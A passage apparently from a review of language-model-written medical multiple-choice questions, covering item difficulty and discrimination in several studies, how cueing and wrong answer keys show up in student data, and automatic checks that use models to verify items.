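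The generated items were harder for the doctors, who scored about two marks lower on them (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7 marks). Yet the difference in mean difficulty index, which is calculated from the same answers, was not statistically significant (P = .29). Scores from 73 doctors are enough to show that these particular 30 items were harder. The difficulty index comparison tests whether another 30 items produced in the same way would also be harder, and difficulty varied too much from item to item to tell from 30 of each kind.

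Difficulty was therefore not the main weakness. The generated items separated strong doctors from weak ones about half as well as the educators' items did. The P value for this difference was .04, above the stricter threshold of .025 that the researchers used because they made two item-level comparisons. They treat the result as borderline and argue that the lower reliability and the larger number of negative items support it. But this support is weaker than it looks, because all these figures come from the same answers and KR-20 falls almost automatically when items correlate weakly with one another.

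The six generated items with negative discrimination may be negative by chance rather than because each has a fault. With only 73 doctors, an item's measured discrimination can easily be 0.1 too high or too low. If every generated item had a true value of 0.09, chance would push about six of them below zero. If every educators' item had a true value of 0.18, the expected number would be about two, close to the three observed.

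Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.49. Sze and colleagues also found that a doctor could score anywhere from eight marks lower to four marks higher on the generated set than on the educators' set, and they conclude that the sets are not interchangeable. But two short, unreliable tests cannot agree closely even when they measure the same thing. With reliabilities of 0.38 and 0.60, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.38 × 0.60) = 0.48, almost identical to the observed 0.49. ChatGPT's items therefore seem to have measured much the same knowledge as the educators' items, but less reliably.

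Some of the noise may come from the distractors. In 17 of the generated items, at least three of the four distractors were each chosen by fewer than 5% of the doctors, compared with 13 of the educators' items. Such an item is nearly a choice between two options. Fourteen generated items and nine of the educators' items had one or two distractors that stronger doctors were more likely to choose. Neither difference was statistically significant, but five of the six generated items with negative discrimination had at least three distractors that hardly anyone chose.

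After each item, the doctors rated its clarity and its relevance to daily practice, and the average ratings for the two sets were nearly the same. Their difficulty ratings did correspond to how many of them got the item right, so they were probably not rating at random. Asking test-takers whether the items seemed good would therefore have revealed little about how well the items discriminated.

### How long would a reliable test have to be?

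A longer test is more reliable because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much:

*R* = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of the existing test, *n* is how many times longer the new test is, and *R* is the reliability of the new test. The formula assumes that the added items are as good as the existing ones. To find the length needed for a target reliability, solve for *n*:

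*n* = *R*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *R*))

To reach the target of 0.70, the generated set needs *n* = (0.70 × 0.62) ÷ (0.38 × 0.30) = 3.81, or about 114 items (3.81 × 30). The educators' set needs *n* = (0.70 × 0.40) ÷ (0.60 × 0.30) = 1.56, or about 47 items. Sze and colleagues give 116 and 48, presumably because they used unrounded reliabilities.

A test made of the generated items would therefore need to be about two and a half times as long. Teachers would save time writing items, but at 90 seconds an item, the test would take students nearly three hours instead of 70 minutes.

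These lengths are very uncertain. Applying the same formula to the ends of the confidence intervals gives 55 to 513 generated items and 26 to 89 educator-written ones. A single item can also change the required length. When the researchers removed one generated item on ethics, the reliability of the remaining 29 rose to 0.45, which would reduce the required length to about 83 items. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose which item to remove after seeing the results.

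At the real examination's length of 180 items, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.79 for a test made entirely of such generated items and 0.90 for one made of the educators' items.

### Results from other groups of students

The study closest in design to the Singapore one had a different result. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock examination in radiology, radiation oncology and nuclear medicine at the University of Cologne. For each of 24 topics, a specialist wrote one item, a second specialist reviewed it, and GPT-4o (April 2025 version) wrote a matching item. In June 2025, 82 students and 46 doctors answered all 48 items. The two sets were almost equal in difficulty and discrimination, and participants did no better than chance at guessing which items the model had written.

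In Australia, 159 fourth-year students took the paediatrics test in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*. Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, wrote half of the 50 items in March 2024, and one consultant paediatrician wrote the other half. The paediatrician's items had higher discrimination (P = .03). Three of Copilot's items had negative discrimination, the lowest at −0.19, while none of the paediatrician's did. Of Copilot's distractors, 47% each attracted fewer than 5% of students, compared with 35% of the paediatrician's.

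But the two Australian sets had nearly identical reliabilities, 0.758 for Copilot's and 0.765 for the paediatrician's, which makes the gap in discrimination less convincing. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of Copilot's items reached the accepted minimum discrimination of 0.20. According to the text, 56% fell short of it, but according to a table, 56% reached it.

*Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 items written by senior staff with 15 written by a fine-tuned OpenAI model. The test was a regular university examination, so the 157 students at Würzburg in Germany had a reason to try hard. Discrimination was poor in both sets and about equal. The abstract says the base model was GPT-4, but the methods section says GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the result cannot be credited to either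 with confidence.

The comparison with the most items is the AHEAD trial at the University of British Columbia, in which human-written questions separated stronger from weaker students better than generated ones did (P = .002). The researchers randomly assigned 258 first-year medical students to one of two mock examinations with 112 items each. ChatGPT-4 wrote one version and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash checked it. People could ask for a new draft but could not edit the text. Second-year medical students wrote the other version and reviewed one another's items. The trial report, *Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, nevertheless describes the two versions as psychometrically comparable.

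| Test | Model | Items (model / human) | Difficulty index (model / human) | Discrimination (model / human) | Measure of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, family medicine | ChatGPT-5.1 | 30 / 30 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.09 / 0.18 | Corrected correlation |
| Cologne, imaging | GPT-4o | 24 / 24 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.27 | Corrected correlation |
| Australia, paediatrics | Copilot | 25 / 25 | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.29 | Strong group minus weak group |
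| Würzburg, anaesthesiology | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15 / 14 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.09 | Strong group minus weak group |
| British Columbia, first year | ChatGPT-4 | 112 / 112 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.19 / 0.25 | Strong group minus weak group |

Two smaller comparisons also disagree. Jongkind, Otto and colleagues, in *Augment, Don't Automate*, put five generated items among 29 human-written ones in a physiology examination for 721 second-year students in Amsterdam. The generated items discriminated better (0.39 against 0.28). In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, the generated items were easier for the 24 interns and residents who took them (0.78 against 0.69), and discrimination did not differ significantly (0.22 for generated items, 0.26 for human-written ones).

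Discrimination figures are not directly comparable between studies that used different measures. At Würzburg, for example, the same generated questions averaged 0.08 on the upper-lower index and 0.17 on the point-biserial correlation.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is who took the test, since questions separate test-takers more easily when their knowledge varies widely. At Cologne, discrimination was 0.29 for GPT-4o's items among students and doctors combined, and the doctors knew much more. Among the students alone, it was 0.20 for the model's items and 0.18 for the specialists' items. The educators' items in Singapore also scored 0.18. Human-written items therefore discriminated equally well in both studies, so the contrast between the studies lies in the generated items.

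In the British Columbia trial, the researchers repeated the analysis without ten participants who had failed to meet the trial's criteria, some of whom had rushed through the examination in under 35 minutes. Discrimination fell from 0.25 to 0.21 for the human-written items and from 0.19 to 0.17 for the generated ones. A student who clicks at random gets most items wrong and ranks at the bottom, which makes every item look better at separating students. Six of the ten had taken the human-written version, so their exclusion explains part of the original gap between the human-written and generated items.

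Easy tests have the opposite problem, because they limit how high an item's discrimination can be. If 95 students in a class of 100 get an item right, the upper-lower index is highest when the five who get it wrong are all among the bottom 27. Even then it is only 5 ÷ 27, or 0.19, however well written the item is. At Würzburg, about 80% of answers were correct. Discrimination was poor there partly because the students were well prepared, and this would have hidden most differences between the two kinds of item.

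The two teams also treated the drafts differently. The Cologne team asked GPT-4o for two candidates on each topic, and five reviewers rejected those with errors, ambiguities, implausible distractors or an unsuitable difficulty. For two topics they rejected both candidates and prompted the model again. They used the chosen items unchanged except for one deleted filler word. In Amsterdam, reviewers judged only 30% of the generated items usable without changes. In both places, the model's items did at least as well as the human-written ones.

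The Singapore team mainly edited drafts. The Australian researchers selected 25 of 120 items for accuracy and range of topics, but say they did not choose by perceived quality. Both found weaker discrimination. One possible explanation is that rejecting a draft removes its weak distractors, while an editor may correct the medicine and the wording but leave those distractors in. The Singapore editors were supposed to check the distractors too, but thinking of a tempting wrong answer is harder than spotting a factual mistake. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by selecting from one batch of drafts, editing the same batch, and giving both versions to the same students.

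Differences between the human writers explain less. The specialists at Cologne had their items peer-reviewed but only matched the model, while the Australian paediatrician did better than Copilot without formal review. The second-year students in British Columbia, who had passed the course only a year earlier, also did better.

Most of these studies had too few items to detect a modest difference. Given the spread of results at Cologne, the true discrimination of GPT-4o's items could be anywhere from about 0.05 lower to 0.08 higher than that of the specialists' items. In Singapore, the range is from 0.16 lower to 0.01 lower. A true disadvantage of 0.03 would fit both studies, so they may not conflict. If items varied as much as they did in Singapore, a study would need about 140 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

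The Amsterdam study had only five generated items, far too few for a general conclusion. The Turkish radiology study described earlier also had five items from each method, and its GPT-4o items also had acceptable or very good discrimination (*Artificial intelligence in radiology examinations*). The British Columbia trial comes closest to having enough items, so it deserves the most weight on unedited items from a GPT-4 model. Its results suggest that these items discriminate slightly less well than items written by senior students.

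They provide little evidence about newer models. ChatGPT-5.1 did worse in Singapore than GPT-4o did in Cologne, but the test-takers, subject and treatment of drafts all differed, so this does not show that newer models write worse items. Even ChatGPT-5.1 is behind the leading models of late 2026.

### What a wrong key looks like in the answers

Statistics from students are useful for finding faulty keys, especially if the teacher looks at every option. Suppose 100 first-year students answer the anaphylaxis item from the previous section, in which the model wrongly marked chlorphenamine as the key. The teacher ranks them by total score and compares the top 27 with the bottom 27:

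| Option | Top 27 | Bottom 27 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Adrenaline | 20 | 8 | +0.44 |
| B. Chlorphenamine (marked as the key) | 5 | 9 | −0.15 |
| C. Hydrocortisone | 1 | 5 | −0.15 |
| D. Salbutamol | 1 | 5 | −0.15 |

For the marked key, the calculation is (5 − 9) ÷ 27 = −0.15, and for adrenaline it is (20 − 8) ÷ 27 = +0.44. Strong students should choose the correct answer more often than weak students do, and each distractor less often. Here, strong students chose adrenaline, a supposed distractor, more often than weak students did. They chose the marked key less often, as they did the other two distractors.

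The +0.44 for adrenaline is a stronger warning than the −0.15 for the key. With only 27 students in each group, a sound but very hard item could easily reach −0.15 by chance, but a true distractor would very rarely reach +0.44. Many reports list only the key's discrimination, so they would omit the better evidence.

Other faults affect discrimination differently. If two options are equally correct, strong students will probably divide between them. In the same class, 13 of the top group and 8 of the bottom group might choose the key, while 12 and 7 choose the other correct option. Both options would then have a discrimination of +0.19, and a teacher who looked only at the key would think the item mediocre and miss that it is unfair. If the stem lacks an essential fact, as in the metformin item without the kidney value, strong students have to guess what the writer had in mind. Their answers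 may then scatter, leaving every option with a discrimination near zero.

The difficulty index alone can point to a problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Generated Questions in Medical Education*, Yapıcı Coşkun, Kıyak and colleagues (2025) gave 97 Turkish medical students 14 items that four chatbots had written in March 2024 and two obstetricians had then reviewed. These items were harder on average than four human-written ones, with a mean difficulty index of 0.30 compared with 0.63. One of the two prompts explicitly called for difficult items, which may explain part of the gap.

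Only 7% of students chose the answer marked correct for a ChatGPT-3.5 item on bleeding after childbirth, and 9% did so for a ChatGPT-4 item on the same subject. Random guessing among five options would produce about 20%, so something must have drawn students towards another answer. The marked answer may have been wrong, a second option may also have been correct, or students may have shared a common misconception. The researchers published no discrimination figures or counts for the individual distractors, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

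Human-written items can have negative discrimination too. Hölzing and colleagues dropped one staff-written item from their comparison because its discrimination was −0.22. Since 86% of the students got it right, a teacher looking only at difficulty would have accepted it. The top and bottom groups had about 42 students each, so roughly nine more students in the top group than in the bottom group missed the item. The researchers mention unclear wording of the key. They kept three generated items with negative discrimination, though none was below −0.07. Putting the dropped item back would lower the staff average from 0.09 to about 0.07, just below the model's average.

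When a pattern looks suspicious, the teacher should check the medical facts before changing the key to the option most popular among strong students. Those students may have learned an outdated rule, or know of a rare exception that the writer overlooked. In Singapore, nine of the educators' own items had distractors that attracted stronger doctors more than weaker ones, and it is unlikely that all nine keys were wrong.

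### What good statistics cannot show

High discrimination means that students who do well on the rest of the test are more likely to get an item right, but it doesn't establish what the test measures. Suppose a model writes 40 items in long, complicated English for students who mostly speak another language at home. The fastest readers will finish more items and understand them better, so they will tend to do well on all 40. Each item could have high discrimination and the whole set could be very reliable, even if reading speed accounted for most of the differences in students' scores.

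An item can also test the wrong subject without any sign of this in the data. The vitamin B12 item described earlier would probably discriminate well in a test on metformin and the kidneys, because students who study hard tend to know both subjects.

A question can have excellent discrimination even when its keyed answer is an error copied from the teaching material. If a lecturer mistypes a fact about metformin on a slide, the students who learned the slide most carefully will choose the wrong keyed answer, and they will also do well on the other questions.

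The researchers in Singapore, Cologne and Würzburg did not classify their questions by whether they required recall or reasoning. The two sets at Cologne separated stronger from weaker students equally well, but one could still have tested memorised facts and the other clinical judgement, since students who are good at one are often good at the other.

The example that Linde and colleagues print shows why the content needs a separate check. GPT-4o's question was about the main aims of follow-up after radiotherapy. The keyed answer was early detection of a recurrence and management of side effects, and the distractors included coordinating billing and meeting legal reporting requirements. Someone with no medical training could probably choose correctly. The matching question by a specialist has much the same weakness, since one of its distractors is an examination done only for statistical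 reporting.

An item with low discrimination can still be worth keeping. If 99 of 100 final-year students know that adrenaline comes first in anaphylaxis, an item testing this will hardly separate them, but a medical school may want it in the examination to find the one student who does not know. In the Singapore study, every doctor answered one of the generated items on diabetes correctly, so its discrimination could not be calculated. The item is useless for ranking those doctors, but it could be a fair check of something they all ought to know.

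A teacher can check whether an item tests what a course taught by giving it to similar students before and after the teaching. If 30% choose the right dose rule for metformin before the lecture and 80% after it, the item probably measures what they learned. If 80% choose it both times, they either knew the rule already or found the answer some other way.

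## Can the questions be answered without the medical knowledge they are meant to test?

Language models can often answer the questions without the medical knowledge they are meant to test. In one experiment, they answered 64% of questions about an organ that does not exist, where blind guessing would score 25%. Two physicians who answered some of the same questions scored only 27%, so students may not benefit from the clues that help the models. No study seems to have tested this on students.

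### How an item gives away its key

This invented item has several cueing faults at once:

> A 45-year-old woman has tingling fingers and a low blood calcium the day after an operation on her thyroid. What is the most likely cause?
>
> - A. Kidney failure
> - B. Injury to the parathyroid glands, or to their blood supply, during the operation
> - C. Pancreatitis
> - D. Vitamin D deficiency

The key, B, is correct. The parathyroid glands control blood calcium and lie against the thyroid, where a surgeon can easily damage them. But a student who has never heard of these glands could still choose B, because it is by far the longest option and the only one with a qualification. It also repeats "operation" from the stem, contains "thyroid", and is the only injury in a list of diseases. Several models also favour position B.

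Writers can easily make the key too long by adding details to make it defensible, which distractors don't need because they only have to be wrong. The checklist in *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* includes long keys and repeated words, along with subtler faults such as a key that shares the most elements with the other options. If the options are "low sodium, high potassium", "low sodium, low potassium", "high sodium, high potassium" and "low sodium, normal potassium", a student can see that "low sodium" appears three times and "high potassium" twice, and pick the option that has both.

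A repaired version of the thyroid item might be:

> A 45-year-old woman has tingling fingers and a low blood calcium the day after surgery for Graves' disease. What is the most likely cause?
>
> - A. Acute pancreatitis
> - B. Chronic kidney disease
> - C. Hypoparathyroidism
> - D. Vitamin D deficiency

The student now has to know that surgeons treat Graves' disease by removing the thyroid, and what lies beside it.

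Some authors use "cueing" more broadly, as in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, to mean recognising an answer in a list instead of producing it unaided. Even the repaired item helps students in this way because it is multiple-choice, but they still need some knowledge to recognise the answer. The faults in the first version are more serious because they help students who know nothing about the subject.

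### Where models put the key, and how long they make it

Abouzeid, Wassef and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots’ Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions*, tested four chatbots at Ulster University in December 2023: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing. Three researchers each gave every chatbot the same prompt for ten first-year learning objectives. The chatbots wrote 117 items with five options each. Added together, their keys fell in these positions:

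| Position of the key | As the chatbots wrote the items | With the options in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 26 |
| B | 36 | 23 |
| C | 27 | 20 |
| D | 18 | 24 |
| E | 5 | 24 |

A student who always chose B would have scored 31%, compared with 20% for guessing at random. Putting the options in alphabetical order removed almost all of that advantage.

Newer models also place correct answers unevenly, at least outside medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write four-option questions on school subjects and news articles. Nearly all of them made D the correct answer less often than an even spread would. On the school subjects, about 83% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers were B or C, judging by its bias score. A student who picked at random between B and C would have scored about 41% on these questions.

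Asking for correct answers to be spread evenly across the letters brought Gemini 3 Pro's bias close to zero on the news questions, though smaller models still had difficulty doing this. Tang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity while it wrote the stem, before it had written any options, partly predicted the correct answer's letter. Shuffling the options with a program afterwards is more dependable than asking the model to vary them, but the teacher must then correct any explanation that refers to an option by its letter.

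Option length is harder to judge, because there seems to be no published measurement of it in medical items written by language models. Human writers sometimes give away the correct answer by making it the longest option. Choosing the longest option is correct for 34.6% of the Spanish examination items that García-Hidalgo and colleagues studied, against 25% by chance. In a bank of dental questions, however, option length was only weakly associated with discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong students from weak ones (*Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*). Long correct answers can still do harm, because if strong and weak students both notice the longest option, the item becomes easier for everyone and its discrimination may hardly change.

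### The cover test

The cover test is NBME's rule that a knowledgeable reader should be able to answer a question from the stem alone, with the options covered. For example, the metformin item without the kidney value fails this test.

The cover test does not detect cueing. The first version of the thyroid item passes, because a surgeon would name parathyroid injury without seeing the options. To look for cueing, a reviewer has to hide the stem and check whether the key can be guessed from the options alone. A sound item can also fail the cover test. "Which of these antibiotics is safest in pregnancy?" is a reasonable question, but nobody can name the expected answer without seeing the list.

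Abouzeid and colleagues applied the cover test to their 117 items. The four chatbots did about equally well, with ChatGPT-4 slightly behind, but with at most 30 items from each chatbot, a small gap could easily be chance. The researchers who judged the items had also generated them, so they may already have seen the options they were supposed to ignore. They did not report how well they agreed with each other. On separate ratings of content and accuracy, seven other assessors agreed hardly more than they would by chance (a Krippendorff alpha of 0.016, where 1 is perfect agreement).

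All four chatbots scored lowest on a different criterion, whether the item made students apply knowledge instead of recalling an isolated fact. The cover test would not reveal this weakness either. For example, a model can write five sentences about a breathless patient, followed by the question "Which nerve supplies the diaphragm?" This item would pass the cover test because any doctor could answer it with the options hidden, but a student who had memorised the nerve could answer it without reading about the patient.

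### An organ that does not exist

A model that answers an ordinary medical question correctly may know the medicine, so Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, for *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all. The models also translated the questions into French, and the researchers shuffled the options.

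Fourteen language models then took the test without seeing either textbook. Two physicians answered 100 of the English questions, also without the textbooks. Later, the researchers gave the test to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with and without the stems.

| Test-taker | What they saw | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | Nothing | 25% |
| Two physicians | Stem and options | 27% each |
| Fourteen models, on average | Stem and options | 63.8% |
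| DeepSeek-V3 | Stem and options | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Options only | 46.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored about 45 points above chance when given the question stem and the options, and about 21 points above chance when given only the options. It therefore achieved roughly half of its advantage over chance without the stem.

One of the printed items contains clues that might well lead someone with no medical training to the correct answer. It describes a night-shift worker with mood swings and tremors who takes little exercise, eats badly and drinks, and asks for the best combination of tests and treatments. The correct option includes a nutritional supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol and adjusting the body clock, which match the patient's problems almost one by one. It is also the longest option. Two of the wrong options propose surgery and a transplant.

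Long keys probably do not explain the overall result, though. The options that DeepSeek-V3 chose were not significantly longer than the others, and since many of those choices were keys, the keys cannot have been much longer on average. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it favored specific options over generic ones and chose an option because it looked like a typical examination answer.

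### What else could explain the scores?

Knowledge of real medicine may explain some of the models' success. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes assumed that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like real ones. This assumption often misled it but sometimes led to the right answer. The invented diseases probably resemble real ones, because a physician wrote the original account of the organ and the models that expanded it had learned from real textbooks. The invented names may also help, since a model could guess that a hormone called Neurostabilin stabilises something in the nervous system.

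The models that took the test may also use similar phrasing to the models that wrote it. If so, they could choose the answer marked correct because of its wording, in a way that no student would notice. GPT-4 Turbo did not benefit from having written some of the questions, since in English it got 65% of its own right and 69% of Claude's. But this does not rule out the explanation, because all these models learned from much the same kinds of text.

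A test-taker who sees only the options can also work out the question from them. The options in the earlier anaphylaxis item were adrenaline, chlorphenamine, hydrocortisone and salbutamol. A doctor who saw only this list could guess that the question was about the first drug for anaphylaxis, and choose adrenaline. The doctor would be using the knowledge the item was meant to test, and the item has no cueing fault.

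Models can also use knowledge to answer a question from its options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options of existing questions and read samples of their reasoning. When a model tried to guess a school science question, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. In other samples, models recalled facts or ruled out false options, which also takes knowledge.

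Some of the models' success at answering from the options alone relied on shallow cues. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer identify the correct answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker (2026)* similarly treats success from the options alone as a sign of a shortcut only when the models guess the missing question incorrectly.

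The physicians' scores are the main reason to doubt that the Glianorex result applies to students. If the questions had contained obvious clues to the answers, the physicians should have scored higher than 27%. But they said that so much depended on invented terms that they guessed, and a student with a mark at stake might look harder for clues. With 100 questions, a score of 27% is also compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 37%, so the physicians may have done slightly better than chance. They rated the questions' English at almost 7 out of 7, where 7 meant the standard of the US licensing examination, but this high rating did not reveal that models could answer the questions without the textbook.

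Griot and colleagues did not include human-written questions about the Glianorex, so their experiment cannot show whether model-written questions give away the key more often. Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that they do. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the key from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a collection of questions from human examinations in many subjects, where chance is 25%. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU that a language model wrote from documents. A model trained on many marked answers can pick up patterns too faint for a student to use, so the gap between human-written and model-written questions may be smaller for people.

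It would be fairly simple to test this directly on students. Researchers could write a short text about an invented organ, have doctors and a current model each write questions from it, and pay students who had not read the text for every correct answer. How far the students scored above the 25% expected from random guessing would measure how much each set of questions helped people find the answers without the text.

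### Taking the options away

Removing the answer options stops them from cueing the answer, but it also removes other help. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreeMedQA, which pairs medical multiple-choice questions with versions that have no options. Without the options, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B scored 39.43 percentage points lower on average, and people scored 22.29 points lower.

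Lucky guesses explain only part of the models' 39-point loss. With four options, guessing adds 25 points for someone who knows none of the answers and 10 points for someone who knows 60% of them. The models must also have used the options to recognise answers they could not produce, to rule out wrong ones, or to pick up clues. When the researchers hid the whole stem and showed only the options, the models beat chance by only 6.70 points on average, although GPT-4o reached 37.34%. Clues in the options alone therefore probably explain a small part of the loss, and recognition and elimination a larger part.

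This finding is mainly about the multiple-choice format. Even when a question is well written, choosing the correct option is weaker evidence of knowledge than giving the same answer without seeing the options. The human result suggests that this is also true of people, though less so than of these three models.

Newer models still do worse without the answer options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models in September 2026 on 2,576 existing medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which did best without options, was much less accurate than it was with them.

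Some of that fall comes from the questions. About a thousand of them were from MedMCQA, which includes the item beginning "HIV can". Without its options, that stem has many correct endings, but a grader comparing answers with the key would accept only one. The item therefore fails the cover test, and a model that gets it wrong may still know a lot about HIV. The scores without options probably understate what the models know.

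## Which automatic checks find wrong or unsupported answers?

Automatic checks find some wrong and unsupported answers, but in published results they also miss many. In a small medical test from 2026, two models each found three of the six factual errors that a clinician had identified, and both raised more false alarms than correct ones. The most informative checks hide the answer key from the model or program doing the checking and compare its answers when it is given more or less of the item.

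### What the verifier sees

A second model can test whether the passage supports the answer marked correct. It gets the passage, the question and the options, and chooses an answer. If it chooses a different option from the marked one, the marked answer may contradict the passage. The model should also be allowed to reply that no option fits, that several do, or that the passage does not settle the question, because a model that has to choose one option will do so even if the question has no correct answer.

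A strong model may answer from memory instead of the passage, as GPT-5 did in the radiology study described earlier when the search returned irrelevant material. The model should therefore quote the sentence it relied on. An ordinary program can confirm that the sentence is in the passage, but not that it supports the answer.

A verifier that sees the answer key may check whether an answer resembles the key instead of whether it is true, so hiding the key matters. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and language models judged open-ended answers while able to see a reference answer. The experts tended to notice clinical and linguistic errors, while the models relied more on wording shared with the reference and often missed errors of context.

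Removing the passage leaves the model with what a student sees, the stem and options. If it answers the metformin item correctly with the lecture notes but not without them, the stem may lack a fact, such as the eGFR of 26, or the model may not have learned the rule that the item is meant to test. The teacher can check which by giving the model the general rules from the notes but not the patient's case. If it still cannot answer correctly, the stem is probably missing a fact about the patient. Hiding the options as well turns this into NBME's cover test, but someone then has to judge whether a free-text answer matches the key.

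A model that sees only the options should do no better than chance. If it does much better over a whole set, the items may have cueing faults. One correct guess is weak evidence of a fault, because the model may have been lucky or inferred the question from the options. The teacher can rewrite a suspected cue, such as a correct option that is longer than the others, and see whether the model's advantage disappears.

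An entailment test checks whether one text follows from another. The verifier turns each option into a statement, such as "The most appropriate change is to stop metformin", and judges whether the passage and the facts in the stem support it, contradict it or do neither. The statement has to say that the option is the *best* one, because distractors may be partly right. Ideally, the passage and stem support the key and contradict every distractor.

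A distractor that gets the result "neither" may still be a correct answer. The ketoacidosis distractor described earlier is correct, but the test would return "neither" for it because the notes do not mention that condition. Someone has to check every distractor with this result against another source.

Entailment tests can perform better in experiments than they would on real items. In *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), GPT-4o judged whether evidence supported answers to questions about biomedical abstracts. It scored about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers had created the unsupported cases by swapping in contradictory evidence. Partial support can be harder to recognise. The paper's own detector, which reads a model's internal activity, scored 0.99 on contradictions and 0.86 on partly supported answers when used with Llama 3 on questions about Wikipedia.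 A key that drops the word "starting" from the metformin rule is closer to partial support than to contradiction.

Finally, several models can answer the question separately, and a program can compare their answers with the answer key. If most of them choose the same option and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. If their answers vary widely, the question may be ambiguous, leave out a necessary fact or simply be hard.

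### From results to a diagnosis

The combination of results is more useful than any one of them:

| Answer with the passage | Answer without the passage | Answer from the options alone | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | No clear favourite | No fault found |
| Key | Cannot tell, or varies between runs | No clear favourite | The stem lacks a fact, or the model does not know the rule |
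| Another option | The same other option | No clear favourite | The key is wrong |
| Passage does not settle it | Key | No clear favourite | The key is probably true but unsupported |
| Key | Another option | No clear favourite | The passage is wrong, out of date or specific to one region, or the model does not know the rule |
| Another option | Key | No clear favourite | The key contradicts the passage but may be better medicine |
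| Key | Key and another option | No clear favourite | A second option is correct, and the passage does not cover it |
| Key | Key | Key, in repeated runs | Cueing, or a model that inferred the question |

A check that tests only whether the source supports the answer would pass the outdated answer on metformin and creatinine described earlier. Comparing a model's answers with and without the old textbook chapter could expose the error, because a current model should give the newer rule without the chapter.

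### Knowledge-dependent answerability

The comparison with and without a source comes partly from Moon, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Dependency of Questions*. They wanted to know whether learning the fact that an item is meant to test enables a student to answer it. They called this knowledge-dependent answerability, or KDA:

KDA = students wrong before seeing the fact but right afterwards ÷ all students wrong before seeing the fact

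Suppose six of ten students miss the metformin item. After reading the rule, five of those six get it right, so KDA is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. If the stem lacked the eGFR, reading the rule would help much less and KDA would be lower.

Moon and colleagues had 116 people answer 480 science questions, some human-written and some partly or wholly generated, before and after seeing the relevant facts. They then replaced the people with 18 language models and calculated an automatic score in two ways. The score that counted right and wrong answers correlated with the human results at 0.80, and the score that used the probability each model gave to the answer marked correct correlated at 0.74.

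Those correlations pool three question sets, and much of the agreement seems to come from differences between the sets. Within two of the sets, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.30. People answered 96% and 99% of the questions in those two sets correctly after seeing the fact, which left little variation to predict. The automatic score is therefore probably more useful for finding a poor set of questions than a poor question in a good set.

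KDA can also miss a second correct answer. One example question asks which option is liquid at 20 °C and offers water, orange juice, a desk and air. The target fact, that water is liquid at that temperature, steers readers towards water, the marked answer, although orange juice is also correct. Metformin notes that omit ketoacidosis would steer readers towards the marked answer in the same way.

Another problem is that the formula leaves out models that were right beforehand, so it becomes 0 ÷ 0 if every model already knew the answer. This would happen often with current models on ordinary medical questions. In the September 2026 tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, 1,448 of 3,076 questions (47%) were answered correctly by all twelve models in the main comparison. Using weaker models or the probability version would avoid some of the problem.

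### Systems that check and rewrite items

Wang and colleagues used automatic checks at two stages in building LiveClin. One copy of o3 criticised each set of questions and sent it back for revision until it passed, for up to ten rounds. Another copy judged the sets, first against the case report and then as an examinee, and rejected 223 of 2,092 (11%). A team of 239 physicians then reviewed the remaining 1,869 sets and approved all but 47.

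In a trial on 200 case reports, physicians approved 84.5% of the first drafts, 93.0% of the versions revised after criticism, and 98.4% of the sets that had also passed the final check. The approval rate for sets written by physicians was 92.5%.

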